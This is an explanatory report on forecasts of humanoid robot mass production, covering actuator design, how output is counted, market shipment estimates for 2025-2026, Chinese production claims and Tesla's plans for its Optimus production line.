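# Forecasts of how fast humanoid and general-purpose robots can be mass-produced

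## What the forecasts count and how a robot is built

A humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, two arms and a head-like unit that carries cameras and other sensors, usually on two legs. It belongs to the wider class of general-purpose robots, which can take on many different physical tasks without anyone rebuilding them for each one. Factories have used robot arms for decades, but most of those arms stand in one place and repeat one job. The makers of humanoids are after the work that people do with their bodies, in buildings and with tools that suit the human shape. Billions of people do such work, and a robot that could replace them cheaply would meet almost unlimited demand, as Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research group Epoch AI argue in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

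Few such robots exist so far. Makers shipped roughly 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while forecasts for the middle of the century run to hundreds of millions in use. In the baseline scenario of *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the management consultancy Roland Berger, makers build 10 million humanoids in 2035 and 100 million in 2050, more than six thousand times the output of 2025. Forecasters disagree about whether and when production will reach that level. Some of the disagreement is about demand, costs, parts and factories, and some is only apparent, because forecasters count different things.

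The word "humanoid" causes confusion because sources define it differently. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades, has only just begun to count humanoids. Its *Humanoid Robot Survey* covers robots with a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and the ability to move about, whether on legs or wheels. By that definition, the IFR counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, less than half of Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 produced. The IFR tally excludes consumer and military machines, according to Reuters's *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The IFR's own announcement, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), adds that the 7,000 are full-size robots, taller than 140 cm. Roland Berger, by contrast, counts compact models of 120 to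 140 cm as an entry-level class of humanoid.

### One joint, from motor to sensor

Mechanically, a humanoid is mostly joints. Each powered joint has an actuator, which combines a motor, a gearbox or screw, sensors and control electronics. To bend an elbow, the robot's computer sends a target angle to the joint's drive electronics, which feed current into the windings of an electric motor. The current creates a magnetic field that pulls the motor's magnets around. Small electric motors spin fast but with little turning force (torque), while an elbow needs to turn slowly with high torque.

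A reducer, a precision gearbox, trades speed for torque. Suppose the motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre. Behind a 100:1 reducer the joint turns 30 times a minute with a torque of nearly 100 newton-metres, less what friction takes. Humanoids use three main kinds:

- In a strain-wave or "harmonic" reducer, an oval plug flexes a thin toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. A full turn of the motor moves the joint by only the difference in teeth, so the unit achieves a high ratio in very little space.
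- In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring.
- In a cycloidal reducer, a disc rolls off-centre inside a ring of pins, which spreads the load over many contacts and helps the unit withstand shocks.

Most makers have chosen strain-wave units for the arms but have not settled on a design for the legs, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025). Some legs use reducers, while others use a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers between a screw and a nut turn the motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) places these screws mainly in the knees and ankles of robots that have to carry loads, where a joint needs thousands of newtons over a short distance.

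The last part of the joint is its sensors. An encoder measures the angle, usually on the motor's side of the reducer. That position improves accuracy because, with a 100:1 ratio, an error of one degree at the motor is only a hundredth of a degree at the elbow. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Sensors* puts the typical joint accuracy of HRP-2, a Japanese humanoid, at a few thousandths of a degree. But an encoder on the motor cannot detect bending or looseness in the gears beyond it, so a few robots also measure the angle on the output side. Many joints also have a torque sensor, so that the robot can detect contact and limit how hard it pushes. The computer compares the readings with its target and corrects the current, in a loop that takes 5 to 10 milliseconds per round according to Roland Berger.

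Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators in a humanoid and Humanoid.guide counts 28 to 44, depending mostly on how elaborate the hands and waist are. According to Humanoid.guide, actuators account for 40 to 60 per cent of the bill of materials, the total cost of purchased parts. Forecasts of robot output are therefore largely forecasts of actuator output. Building a million robots a year with 30 actuators each would take 30 million actuators, and precision reducers and screws are among the parts in shortest supply.

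### The rest of the machine

The H2, for example, a full-size model from the Chinese maker Unitree, stands 182 cm tall and weighs about 70 kg with its battery. It has 31 joints: six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the neck. A leg joint can produce up to 360 newton-metres of torque and an arm joint up to 120, and each arm can carry about 7 kg in normal use. The frame is made of aluminium, titanium alloy and engineering plastics.

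Those 31 joints do not include fingers. Unitree offers dexterous hands only with the developer version of the H2. Hands are a large part of the difficulty because they pack many small motors, tendons and touch sensors into a small space and knock against things all day. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators per hand by Denain and Rivière's count, more than many humanoids have in the rest of the body. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use.

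The H2's 0.972 kilowatt-hour battery runs the robot for about three hours, which implies an average draw of roughly 320 watts. Short peaks go much higher. *ToddlerBot* (2025), a paper on a small open-source humanoid, notes that power supplies for full-size machines often exceed 2 kilowatts. *Stay Seated* (Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii, 2026), a paper on a humanoid that learns to move about on a chair with castors, points out that robots with very low gear ratios use energy even when standing still, because their motors must keep drawing current, and giving off heat, to hold the body up. At three hours per charge, an eight-hour shift takes three batteries or two long charging breaks. Roland Berger puts the current running time of humanoids at 2 to 8 hours and the industry's target for 2028 at 16 hours.

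The robot's remaining parts are cameras, microphones and computers. The basic H2 runs on an ordinary Intel processor. Unitree's newer H2 Plus has the same 31 joint motors and carries an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a computer for running AI models on board.

### Five numbers for the same year

News reports about robot output use at least five different quantities, often without specifying which. The example of an invented company, Alder Robotics, shows how much these quantities can differ.

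| Quantity | What it counts | Alder in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced order | Robots that a customer has said it will or may buy, often over several years | 20,000 |
| Capacity | The yearly output that the production line is meant to reach | 10,000 |
| Production | Robots that the company completes in the year | 1,200 |
| Shipments | Robots that it sends to customers in the year | 900 |
| Fleet | Robots in working use at the end of the year | 650 |

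A warehouse operator has agreed to buy "up to" 20,000 robots over five years but can cancel the order. The new plant could make 10,000 a year, but it is short of reducers and runs one shift, so it completes 1,200. Alder keeps 300 of them for testing and gathering training data, and ships 900. Of those, 500 start work and 400 are still in crates or in university laboratories in December. Customers already had 250 robots at work in January, and 100 wore out during the year, so 650 are at work at the end of it. A newspaper could truthfully print the number ordered (20,000), the plant's yearly capacity (10,000), or the number built (1,200), shipped (900) or at work (650), and the largest figure is about thirty times the smallest.

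Agility Robotics, an American maker, has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab plant, while Denain and Rivière put current output there at 150 to 500. Even the established statistics for factory arms don't clearly separate shipments from working robots. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook, explains that the IFR would like to count robots where customers install them but accepts shipment figures. A shipped robot may spend months in transit, in a warehouse or with the firm that is fitting it into a production line. The gap is larger for humanoids. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 were not doing productive work and had gone to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate data for AI models.

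### How a fleet grows

Yearly output and fleet are connected by simple bookkeeping. Next year's fleet equals this year's fleet, plus the robots that enter service, minus the robots that retire:

*fleet next year = fleet this year + output − retirements*

If output stays level for long enough, retirements catch up with it and the fleet stops growing. From then on:

*fleet = yearly output × working life*

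The size of the fleet that manufacturers can sustain depends as much on how long the robots last as on how many are built each year. A fleet of 300 million needs 37.5 million replacements a year if each robot lasts eight years, 60 million if each lasts five, and 25 million if each lasts twelve.

Nobody yet knows which of these is closest, since hardly any humanoids have been at work for long. The IFR assumes that factory arms last twelve years, and Müller mentions an older study that suggested fifteen, but he expects low-cost robots to last less than five. Unitree's warranty on the H2 is 8 or 12 months, depending on the version. Parts can also wear out well before the robot does. If hands last one year, a fleet of 300 million two-handed robots would need 600 million replacement hands a year.

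The level-output formula overstates the fleet of an industry that is still growing, because fewer robots were made in earlier years. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the IFR reports that the number of factory arms in use rose 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million, with more than 600,000 new installations, which implies that about 200,000 were retired. Multiplying 600,000 by twelve years would give 7.2 million, well above the actual 5 million. The gap is much wider when growth is very fast. If output doubles every year, the whole fleet is only about twice the latest year's production, so an industry that has just reached 37.5 million robots a year has about 75 million in use and needs years more at that rate to reach 300 million.

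### Doubling times and the S-curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. The usual way to express it is the doubling time. If output starts at *Q₀* and doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it is

*Q = Q₀ × 2^(t/T)*

Going from 16,000 robots a year to 37.5 million takes a little over eleven doublings, so the time required depends on the doubling time, *T*. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output doubled about every 6 months between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, the increase would take less than six years. Output of four-legged robots doubled every 10 months, a pace at which it would take about nine years. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, doubled every 98 months, which would stretch it to about ninety years.

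Denain and Rivière extend the humanoid trend to 2031 and get about 75 million robots a year, but they don't trust this figure much. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots, which inspect and guard sites for paying customers, more reliable.

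No product doubles for ever. Sales of a successful one tend to follow an S-curve: slow at first, then steep, then flat as the market fills. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to how much of the ceiling is already used up:

*growth rate = r × (1 − Q/K)*

Here *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* the ceiling. While *Q* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the curve looks exponential. At 16,000 robots a year, a ceiling of 10 million would have slowed growth by less than 0.2 per cent, and a ceiling of 1 billion by even less, so forecasters can't tell from sales data which ceiling is right. For long-range forecasts, they generally set the ceiling by assuming how many jobs or households will use a robot.

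Ceilings can also move. Sales of robotic arms had long plateaued before China's industrial expansion set off new growth in the 2010s. When the total number of robots in use reaches a ceiling, yearly output may have to fall. If makers raised output to 60 million robots a year to fill a market of 300 million quickly, and each robot lasted eight years, demand would then drop to 37.5 million replacements a year. Companies therefore have a reason not to build factories as fast as they could.

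### Who expects what

Robot makers base their forecasts mainly on their own plans for factory size, falling prices and dates, and their figures are usually capacities or targets. Market analysts start from prices, labour shortages and the history of other industries. Bank of America, for instance, expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030, Reuters reported. At that rate, shipments would double about every 13 months, half the speed of the recent trend.

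Some researchers think both groups leave out the most important effect. Once robots can assemble robots and help build factories, the robots produced would help increase production further, and doubling times could shorten, whereas on an S-curve they lengthen. Denain and Rivière agree that this feedback would eventually become crucial, but expect it to begin only after many capable robots are already at work.

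Other critics doubt that robots should be humanoid. Wheels and grippers are cheaper than legs and hands. Even Roland Berger, whose forecast is among the optimistic ones, concedes that the human shape offers little advantage over more traditional machines in many early factory uses. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners.

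## How many humanoids are being made and who buys them

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids are made worldwide, as ChinaTechNews (2026) noted when it compared different totals for the first half of 2026. Most published figures are estimates by market research firms, and the highest exceed the lowest by a third or more. For 2025, they range from Omdia's 13,000 (reported by TechNode, 2026) to IDC's 18,000 (reported by CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint Research puts installations at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026), which matches Denain and Rivière's estimate of production.

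Three firms also counted shipments for the first half of 2026. The lowest total, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), is from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm. Counterpoint Research's total (2026) is in the middle, and IDC's, reported in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), is the highest. A Chinese industry body, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, claims a higher total than any of the three for Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter, which brought its nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

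| Period | Who counted | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Omdia | 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 3,600 |
| 2025 | Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | 5,100 | 4,300 | 6,600 |
| 2025 | Denain and Rivière (production) | 16,000 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | IDC | 18,000 | 5,200 | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | 5,300 |
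| First half of 2026 | IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| First half of 2026 | Industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | over 30,000 | – | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | over 16,000 | 4,600 | 4,200 | 7,200 |

The two largest makers are AgiBot, in Shanghai, and Unitree, in Hangzhou. Counterpoint gives their figures for 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 as percentages, which are converted here into numbers of robots. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

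### Why the counts differ

The firms disagree less about the two leaders than about everybody else. Their estimates for AgiBot and Unitree combined in the first half of 2026 range from 13,600 to 16,700 robots. For all other makers, IDC estimates about 11,400, more than twice as many as either of the other firms does. One probable reason is that IDC counts cheap small models that the other firms leave out. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) cites IDC as saying that makers have begun selling small humanoids to individuals online, as companions and for teaching children. One such model, Noetix's Bumi, costs less than $1,600.

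Humanoid counts also depend on whether they include robots on wheels. Counterpoint ranks Galbot third for the first half of 2026, and Galbot's new model for factories and warehouses is a two-armed machine on wheels. Unitree excludes its own two-armed wheeled machines from its humanoid figures.

Outside estimates can also be wrong. In early January 2026, Omdia estimated that Unitree had shipped 4,200 humanoids in 2025, and Counterpoint's percentage implies about the same number. Later that month, Unitree (2026) issued a statement against misinformation about its sales, saying it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025 and built more than 6,500. Both analysts' figures were too low by more than 1,000 robots for one of the two best-known humanoid companies. By June, Omdia had raised its estimate to more than 5,000, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market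 with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Unitree's statement also provides a rare comparison of production and shipments. About 15 per cent of the humanoids it built in 2025 had not reached a customer.

AgiBot has quoted outside estimates of its shipments, although it must know how many robots it delivers. In late September it put its first-half shipments at over 8,600, which is IDC's figure, according to *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (胡, 2026). A month later it put them at 9,700, citing Counterpoint, in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

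Some of the difference depends on whether the counts include robots that stay with the company that made them. Counterpoint counted "installations" in 2025 and attributed nearly 5 per cent of them, or almost 800 robots, to Tesla, whereas Omdia put Tesla at a few hundred at most. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China is the most restrictive, leaving out prototypes, trials before an order and internal use (Global Times, 2026).

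IDC's data have produced two figures for China's share of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026. Koetsier explains that Chinese companies made 95 per cent of them and Chinese customers bought 77.9 per cent. If Chinese customers bought hardly any foreign humanoids, China exported roughly 4,000 in those six months.

### Growth during 2026

Whichever count is right, growth has been very fast. Counterpoint puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at almost four times those of a year earlier, which means they doubled about every six months, the same pace Denain and Rivière measured for 2022 to 2025. IDC's increase of 432 per cent implies a doubling every five months.

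Growth slowed in the third quarter, when shipments of 16,000 were about 45 per cent above the quarterly average for the first half. The midpoints of the two periods are four and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, but a slowdown of this size would not be surprising. Denain and Rivière assume in one scenario that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027, with output then at roughly 200,000 a year. Starting from the third quarter's annual rate of 64,000, output could reach that level by then with a nine-month doubling time.

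UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker, accounted for more than half of the third quarter's increase over that average. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half and about 3,200 in the third quarter, based on the market shares in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). A new series of lifelike robots for receiving visitors lifted its sales. AgiBot's third-quarter shipments were slightly below its quarterly average for the first half.

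Counterpoint predicted in August that shipments would exceed 50,000 in 2026. GDN Online reported that Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. Reaching 50,000 would require 12,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, and reaching 60,000 would require 22,000, so both forecasts are achievable.

### The ministry's 100,000

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology expects far more. Gan Xiaobin, a ministry official, said on 7 July that China would make more than 100,000 humanoids this year, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, repeated the forecast on 19 October. Wei added that China had developed more than 400 models and produced more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June, as 高 (2026) reports in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000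 units this year*.

Wei's wording doesn't make clear whether Chinese makers built those 40,000 in six months or since the industry began. The second is much more likely. The number of models is a running total (the ministry put it at more than 330 for 2025), so the production figure given with it probably is too.

The makers' own totals also suggest that the figure of 40,000 covers several years rather than half a year. By early June Unitree had made about 11,000 two-legged humanoids, and AgiBot completed its 15,000th robot later that month, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Together that is 26,000, which leaves about 14,000 for all other Chinese makers over several years. The two companies had built at least 11,500 of their 26,000 robots by the end of 2025, so they could have made at most about 15,000 in the first half of 2026. For the half-year reading to be right, the other Chinese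 makers would have had to produce 25,000 in those six months, more than twice even IDC's count for them and all foreign makers combined. Only the industry alliance's figure of 30,000 shipments fits the half-year reading better.

The same subtraction makes Counterpoint's figure of 7,000 for Unitree doubtful, unless it includes the wheeled machines. Unitree could have built at most 4,500 two-legged humanoids between January and early June, and it had about 1,000 left over from 2025. IDC's 5,000 and Smart Analytics Global's 5,900 fit those limits better.

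If the 40,000 is cumulative, Chinese makers built perhaps 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and would need to build another 75,000 in the second half to reach the ministry's forecast. Counterpoint counted only 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter. Either output will jump to around 60,000 in the fourth quarter, or makers are accumulating unsold robots, or the ministry counts many small machines that Counterpoint does not. The difference in counting seems the most plausible explanation, though some robots may also be unsold. Shipments of 50,000 to 60,000 are a safer starting point for forecasts.

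This dispute matters less for long-run forecasts, because starting from 100,000 robots a year rather than 50,000 brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling, which takes six to nine months at recent rates.

### What buyers do with the robots

Most humanoids still go to entertainment, data production and research, which together took more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. Guiding and serving customers took about 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 per cent, and warehousing and logistics 5 per cent. The shares for manufacturing and for warehousing and logistics together come to about 4,000 robots worldwide.

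IDC uses different categories but gets a similar result. Research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69 per cent of shipments, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025. In data-collection centres, robots practise tasks and developers use the recordings to train AI models. Part of this demand therefore comes from the industry and its sponsors, who buy robots now in the hope of making later models worth buying.

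Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both firms. According to TechNode, it says that industrial and commercial applications took more than 70 per cent of shipments, up from about half the year before. Much of the conflict may come from the word "commercial", which could include entertainment, such as a robot dancing at the opening of a shopping centre. Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37 per cent. Entertainment earned somewhat more than data production in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. If entertainment also accounts for a little over half of the remaining 63 per cent of robots, adding it brings the total to about 70 per cent. On that reading, Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint describe the same market, and the industrial and commercial figure includes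 a large number of entertainment robots.

Shares of revenue are also easy to confuse with shares of robots shipped. Counterpoint says manufacturing's share of shipments rose, although it gave manufacturing 17 per cent of sales revenue in 2025 and 13 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Robots for factory work tend to be large and expensive, so they make up a larger share of revenue than of shipments.

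Service uses in shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the third quarter's increase, DIGITIMES reported. Most factory and warehouse projects are still trials, according to Ethan Qi of Counterpoint, cited by Infox.ru. Counterpoint expects wider use there in the first half of 2027. In January, Counterpoint forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of installations in 2027, which would require their share to quadruple from 18 per cent.

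### Who pays

The Chinese state is a large customer. Chinese buyers ordered more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) worth of humanoids in 2025, with many orders coming from state-owned enterprises for power plants, data centres and entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Chan cites. That is about two thirds of the $440 million that IDC estimates makers earned from humanoids worldwide that year, although some of the orders may be for later delivery. IDC also names local governments and industrial parks among those pushing purchases forward, 胡 reports. Sales to state firms help makers build up production, but they are weaker evidence that the robots earn back their cost, since the buyers may be carrying out industrial policy. The Chinese government warned of a bubble in 2025.

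Rental companies are also important buyers. Counterpoint says they use AgiBot's X2 widely for entertainment in China, and that AgiBot promotes renting through a platform called Sharebot. If a maker owns part of a rental company, a robot shipped there has only moved between related businesses, and no outside customer has yet decided to keep it. The same problem arises when a customer has invested in the maker. The shipment counts above don't separate these sales from the rest.

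Orders are even weaker evidence. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, said in the spring of 2026 that it had about 1,000 orders for a robot priced at around $99,000, from buyers including coffee chains and hotels. It had built a few hundred, and said it could deliver 5,000 within the year, depending on orders. Some investors think a lack of customers is the bigger constraint. Chibo Tang of the venture capital firm Gobi Partners told Chan that without more demand these companies cannot really move into mass production.

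### One big customer, traced to the ground

Outsiders can partly track the deployment of robots at the Chimelong theme parks in southern China. AgiBot has had more than 300 robots on regular duty at Chimelong's Spaceship park in Hengqin since 24 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Counterpoint expects Chimelong's parks to have nearly 1,000 by the end of the year, so about a third of the expected robots were in place by late September.

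The 300 robots in the park perform, guide visitors, serve in shops and play table tennis with guests at more than a hundred spots, eight hours a day, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%* (2026). AgiBot has also placed 100 robots as guides in the shops of Aishida, a cookware brand, where they are on duty more than ten hours a day. These accounts read like company publicity, and neither gives figures for breakdowns or for the people who look after the robots, but 300 robots in a public place are hard to fake. The park and the shops together account for about 2 per cent of the 20,000 robots AgiBot had built by September.

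### How to discount an announcement

An outsider can reduce a headline number to something more useful in five steps:

1. Keep only the robots that the customer is bound to buy. A framework agreement, or an order for "up to" some number, counts as zero until a firm order follows.
2. Divide by the number of years that the order covers.
3. Compare the result with what the maker delivered to all its customers in the past year. Counterpoint expects worldwide shipments to roughly triple in 2026, so a promise to grow much faster than that needs a special reason.
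4. Take away robots for the maker's own use and for companies related to it.
5. Ask what the rest will do. A forecast about replacing labour should give little weight to robots that go on stage or into data collection.

Suppose a maker delivered 400 robots last year and now announces an agreement for 10,000 over four years, of which 2,000 are firm orders. The firm orders average 500 a year, a believable increase. If 100 of those 500 go to a rental company that the maker partly owns, 400 a year go to other buyers, which is 4 per cent of the 10,000 announced.

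Better disclosure would make much of this guesswork unnecessary. Unitree is now listed in Shanghai and publishes regular accounts. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 1.15 billion yuan, up 49 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), but revenue alone doesn't show how many humanoids it sold. Smart Analytics Global puts the growth in Unitree's humanoid shipments over the same period at 170 per cent. Both growth rates could be right if prices fell or if sales of its four-legged robots grew more slowly. Audited unit sales for each model, with related customers listed separately, would show how many humanoids Unitree sold and how many went to those customers.

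To judge whether the robots are useful, an outsider would need to know how many customers bought more after a year and how many hours each robot worked without a person steering it. At Chimelong, 300 robots working eight hours a day should total about 70,000 hours a month. If AgiBot published the actual figure and the number of staff who keep the robots running, other theme parks could work out whether to buy them.

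## Tesla's plan to build Optimus like a car

Tesla designed its first Optimus line, in its car factory in Fremont, California, to build 1 million robots a year, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). That is nearly twenty times as many humanoids as the whole industry is likely to ship in 2026. Tesla is designing a second line, in Texas, to reach 10 million a year in the long term. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has also talked of a line for 100 million a year, and joked that it might have to be on Mars (quoted in Briefly's *Tesla Optimus' pilot line will already have an incredible annual output*).

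### Why Tesla thinks it can

The plan relies on the overlap between electric cars and humanoids. Both need a battery, motors, power electronics, cameras and a computer that turns images into movement. Tesla already makes or designs most of these for its cars, and can test robots in its own factories before selling any. Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus* presents this overlap as an advantage over other makers, who are only beginning to build production systems.

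Tesla also intends to make more of the robot's parts itself than most manufacturers would. Teslarati reported that Musk said in October 2025 that Optimus could succeed only if Tesla was vertically integrated, meaning that it makes its own parts. In July 2026, however, Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter investor call that Tesla designs the robot's circuit boards but suppliers still fabricate them (Tesla 2026). Tesla also designs its own AI chips and relies on Samsung and TSMC to make them. Musk expects Tesla to do much more of this work in-house on the Texas line, which will build a later version called Optimus 4.

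High volume is supposed to make the robot cheap. Musk's long-term price target is $20,000, according to *Elon's Interplanetary Stack* (2026), from the blog Nexairi. Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts, so they could cost at most $2 each on average, even if Tesla spent the entire $20,000 on them.

Tesla's target price of $20,000 depends on running the production line at full capacity. Suppose a line costs $5 billion and lasts five years. At 1 million robots a year, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot. At 50,000 a year, it adds $20,000, which is the whole target price. Musk has said that Optimus could bring in more than $10 trillion in the long term, according to Fortune (2025). If that came from selling robots at $20,000, Tesla would have to sell more than 500 million of them, far more than one line could make.

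### Which car-making methods carry over

Line balancing works almost the same way for robots as for cars. Engineers divide the available time by the number of products they want to get the longest time any station on the line may take. To meet Tesla's goal of about 20,000 robots a week at Fremont, a line running day and night would have to finish one every 30 seconds. A job that takes five minutes would need ten stations working side by side. Tesla has experience with this kind of pace, since the neighbouring Model 3 and Model Y lines have a capacity of more than 550,000 cars a year, or about one a minute.

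Battery supply should also be manageable. A million packs a year the size of the one in Unitree's H2 would need about 1 gigawatt-hour of cells, and Tesla's cell plant in Texas has a capacity of more than 40 gigawatt-hours a year.

Motors are a harder case, because Tesla's existing motor lines are much less useful for building robots than its knowledge of magnets, windings and motor control. Tesla built 1.65 million vehicles in 2025, with at most three drive motors each, so it needed fewer than 5 million motors. A million humanoids would need some 30 million actuators, not counting the fingers. Robot motors are also much smaller than car motors, and car factories do not use reducers and screws in the numbers that humanoids would require.

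Tesla's casting and stamping methods carry over only partly to Optimus. Tesla casts large sections of its car bodies in one piece and stamps sheet metal into panels. A 70-kilogram robot has a frame but hardly any large panels, so Tesla has little use for its biggest presses in making one. Many of the robot's metal parts are small and intricate. Karn Budhiraj, a Tesla executive, said on the July call that suppliers were investing in metal injection moulding, which shapes a mixture of metal powder and binder in a mould, then fuses the powder in a furnace. Budhiraj contrasted this and other robot technologies with Tesla's traditional supply chain for vehicles.

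Automated testing helps find bad assembly, but it can't quickly show how long a robot will last. A ten-minute check of every joint would need about 20 test benches at full production speed, which is affordable. But someone has to run a robot for six months to learn whether it survives six months, and if engineers then change a gear, that part of the test starts over. Breakdowns are also more awkward than with cars because, as Musk pointed out, a failed Optimus has no wheels and somebody has to carry it away.

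The greatest difference is the lack of suppliers. When Tesla designed a car, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that had made them for decades. Musk said in July that Optimus would be the hardest product to scale that Tesla had ever built, because it had no supply chain and everything on it was new. The explanation is believable, though he has an interest in lowering expectations before a slow start. Every humanoid maker also faces the separate problem of whether suppliers can make enough precision reducers and screws.

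### As slow as the slowest part

On the first-quarter call in April, Musk said the line would move only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" of the 10,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). A factory cannot finish a robot that lacks one part, so the scarcest part sets the output:

*robots per week = the smallest value, across all parts, of (weekly supply of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot)*

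Suppose each robot needs 40 gears of a certain type and the supplier delivers 200,000 a week. Tesla can then build only 5,000 robots a week, even if it has enough of most other parts for 20,000. The unused parts accumulate and tie up money. If the gear supplier doubles its deliveries but Tesla has enough finger coverings for only 6,000 robots a week, output rises only to 6,000. Tesla therefore has to fix many shortages before output rises much.

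The number of parts makes shortages likely. If each of 10,000 parts had a 99.99 per cent chance of arriving on time in a given week, and the risks were independent, the chance of all of them arriving on time would be 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be less than one in 20,000. Manufacturers keep stocks to get through short interruptions, but these are of little use when a part's design keeps changing or nobody has yet made it in volume.

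Cars have thousands of parts too, but most parts in a new model resemble ones that suppliers already make. This difference is why Musk expects the start of the Optimus S-curve to be unusually long and flat. His argument also implies that it is hard to predict output from a nearly complete production line. A shortage of one small gear could limit a line ready to make 20,000 robots a week to a few hundred.

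### From car line to robot line in 2026

Tesla announced in January that it would stop making the Model S and Model X, its oldest cars, and use their space for Optimus. The City of Fremont welcomed the news in *Fremont Tesla Factory Chosen as Location for Optimus Manufacturing Line* (2026) and stressed that Tesla would keep making the Model 3 and Model Y in Fremont. The space had become easy to give up because sales of the older cars had fallen to about 30,000 a year, Electrek reported, far below the 100,000 Tesla had listed as the line's capacity.

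In April, Tesla still listed both Optimus sites as "Construction". Musk planned to start production in late July or August, four months after Tesla began converting the old line, and declined to set a 2026 output target. Tesla showed a pilot line in May (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory*).

By July the old lines were gone, workers were installing the new ones, and construction of the Texas building was well under way, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Tesla planned to send the first robots to its "Optimus Academy" to practise tasks and generate training data. Under the capacity table, Tesla warned that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

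In early October Tesla was aiming for 1,000 robots a week, according to *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026). On 21 October, Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont and that the first robots of mass-production quality had left the line. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla changed the line's status to "Early Ramp" but left its capacity blank and disclosed no output, orders or revenue. The early stage of production doesn't fully explain the missing capacity figure, because in July Tesla gave one for a Nevada battery plant that was also in "Early Ramp".

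*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the further details Musk gave on the call that day. Tesla had installed most of the line. Reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing. Musk expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or continuous.

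Several basic problems remain. The main one is the hand, whose fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough for constant use. A Tesla engineer also said that custom gears are not yet reliable enough. Musk wants to be sure that robots don't wear out after a month. The robot's AI is also unfinished, and Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the Academy to help train it. None of these would be sold, and building them at 1,000 a week would take 10 to 20 weeks.

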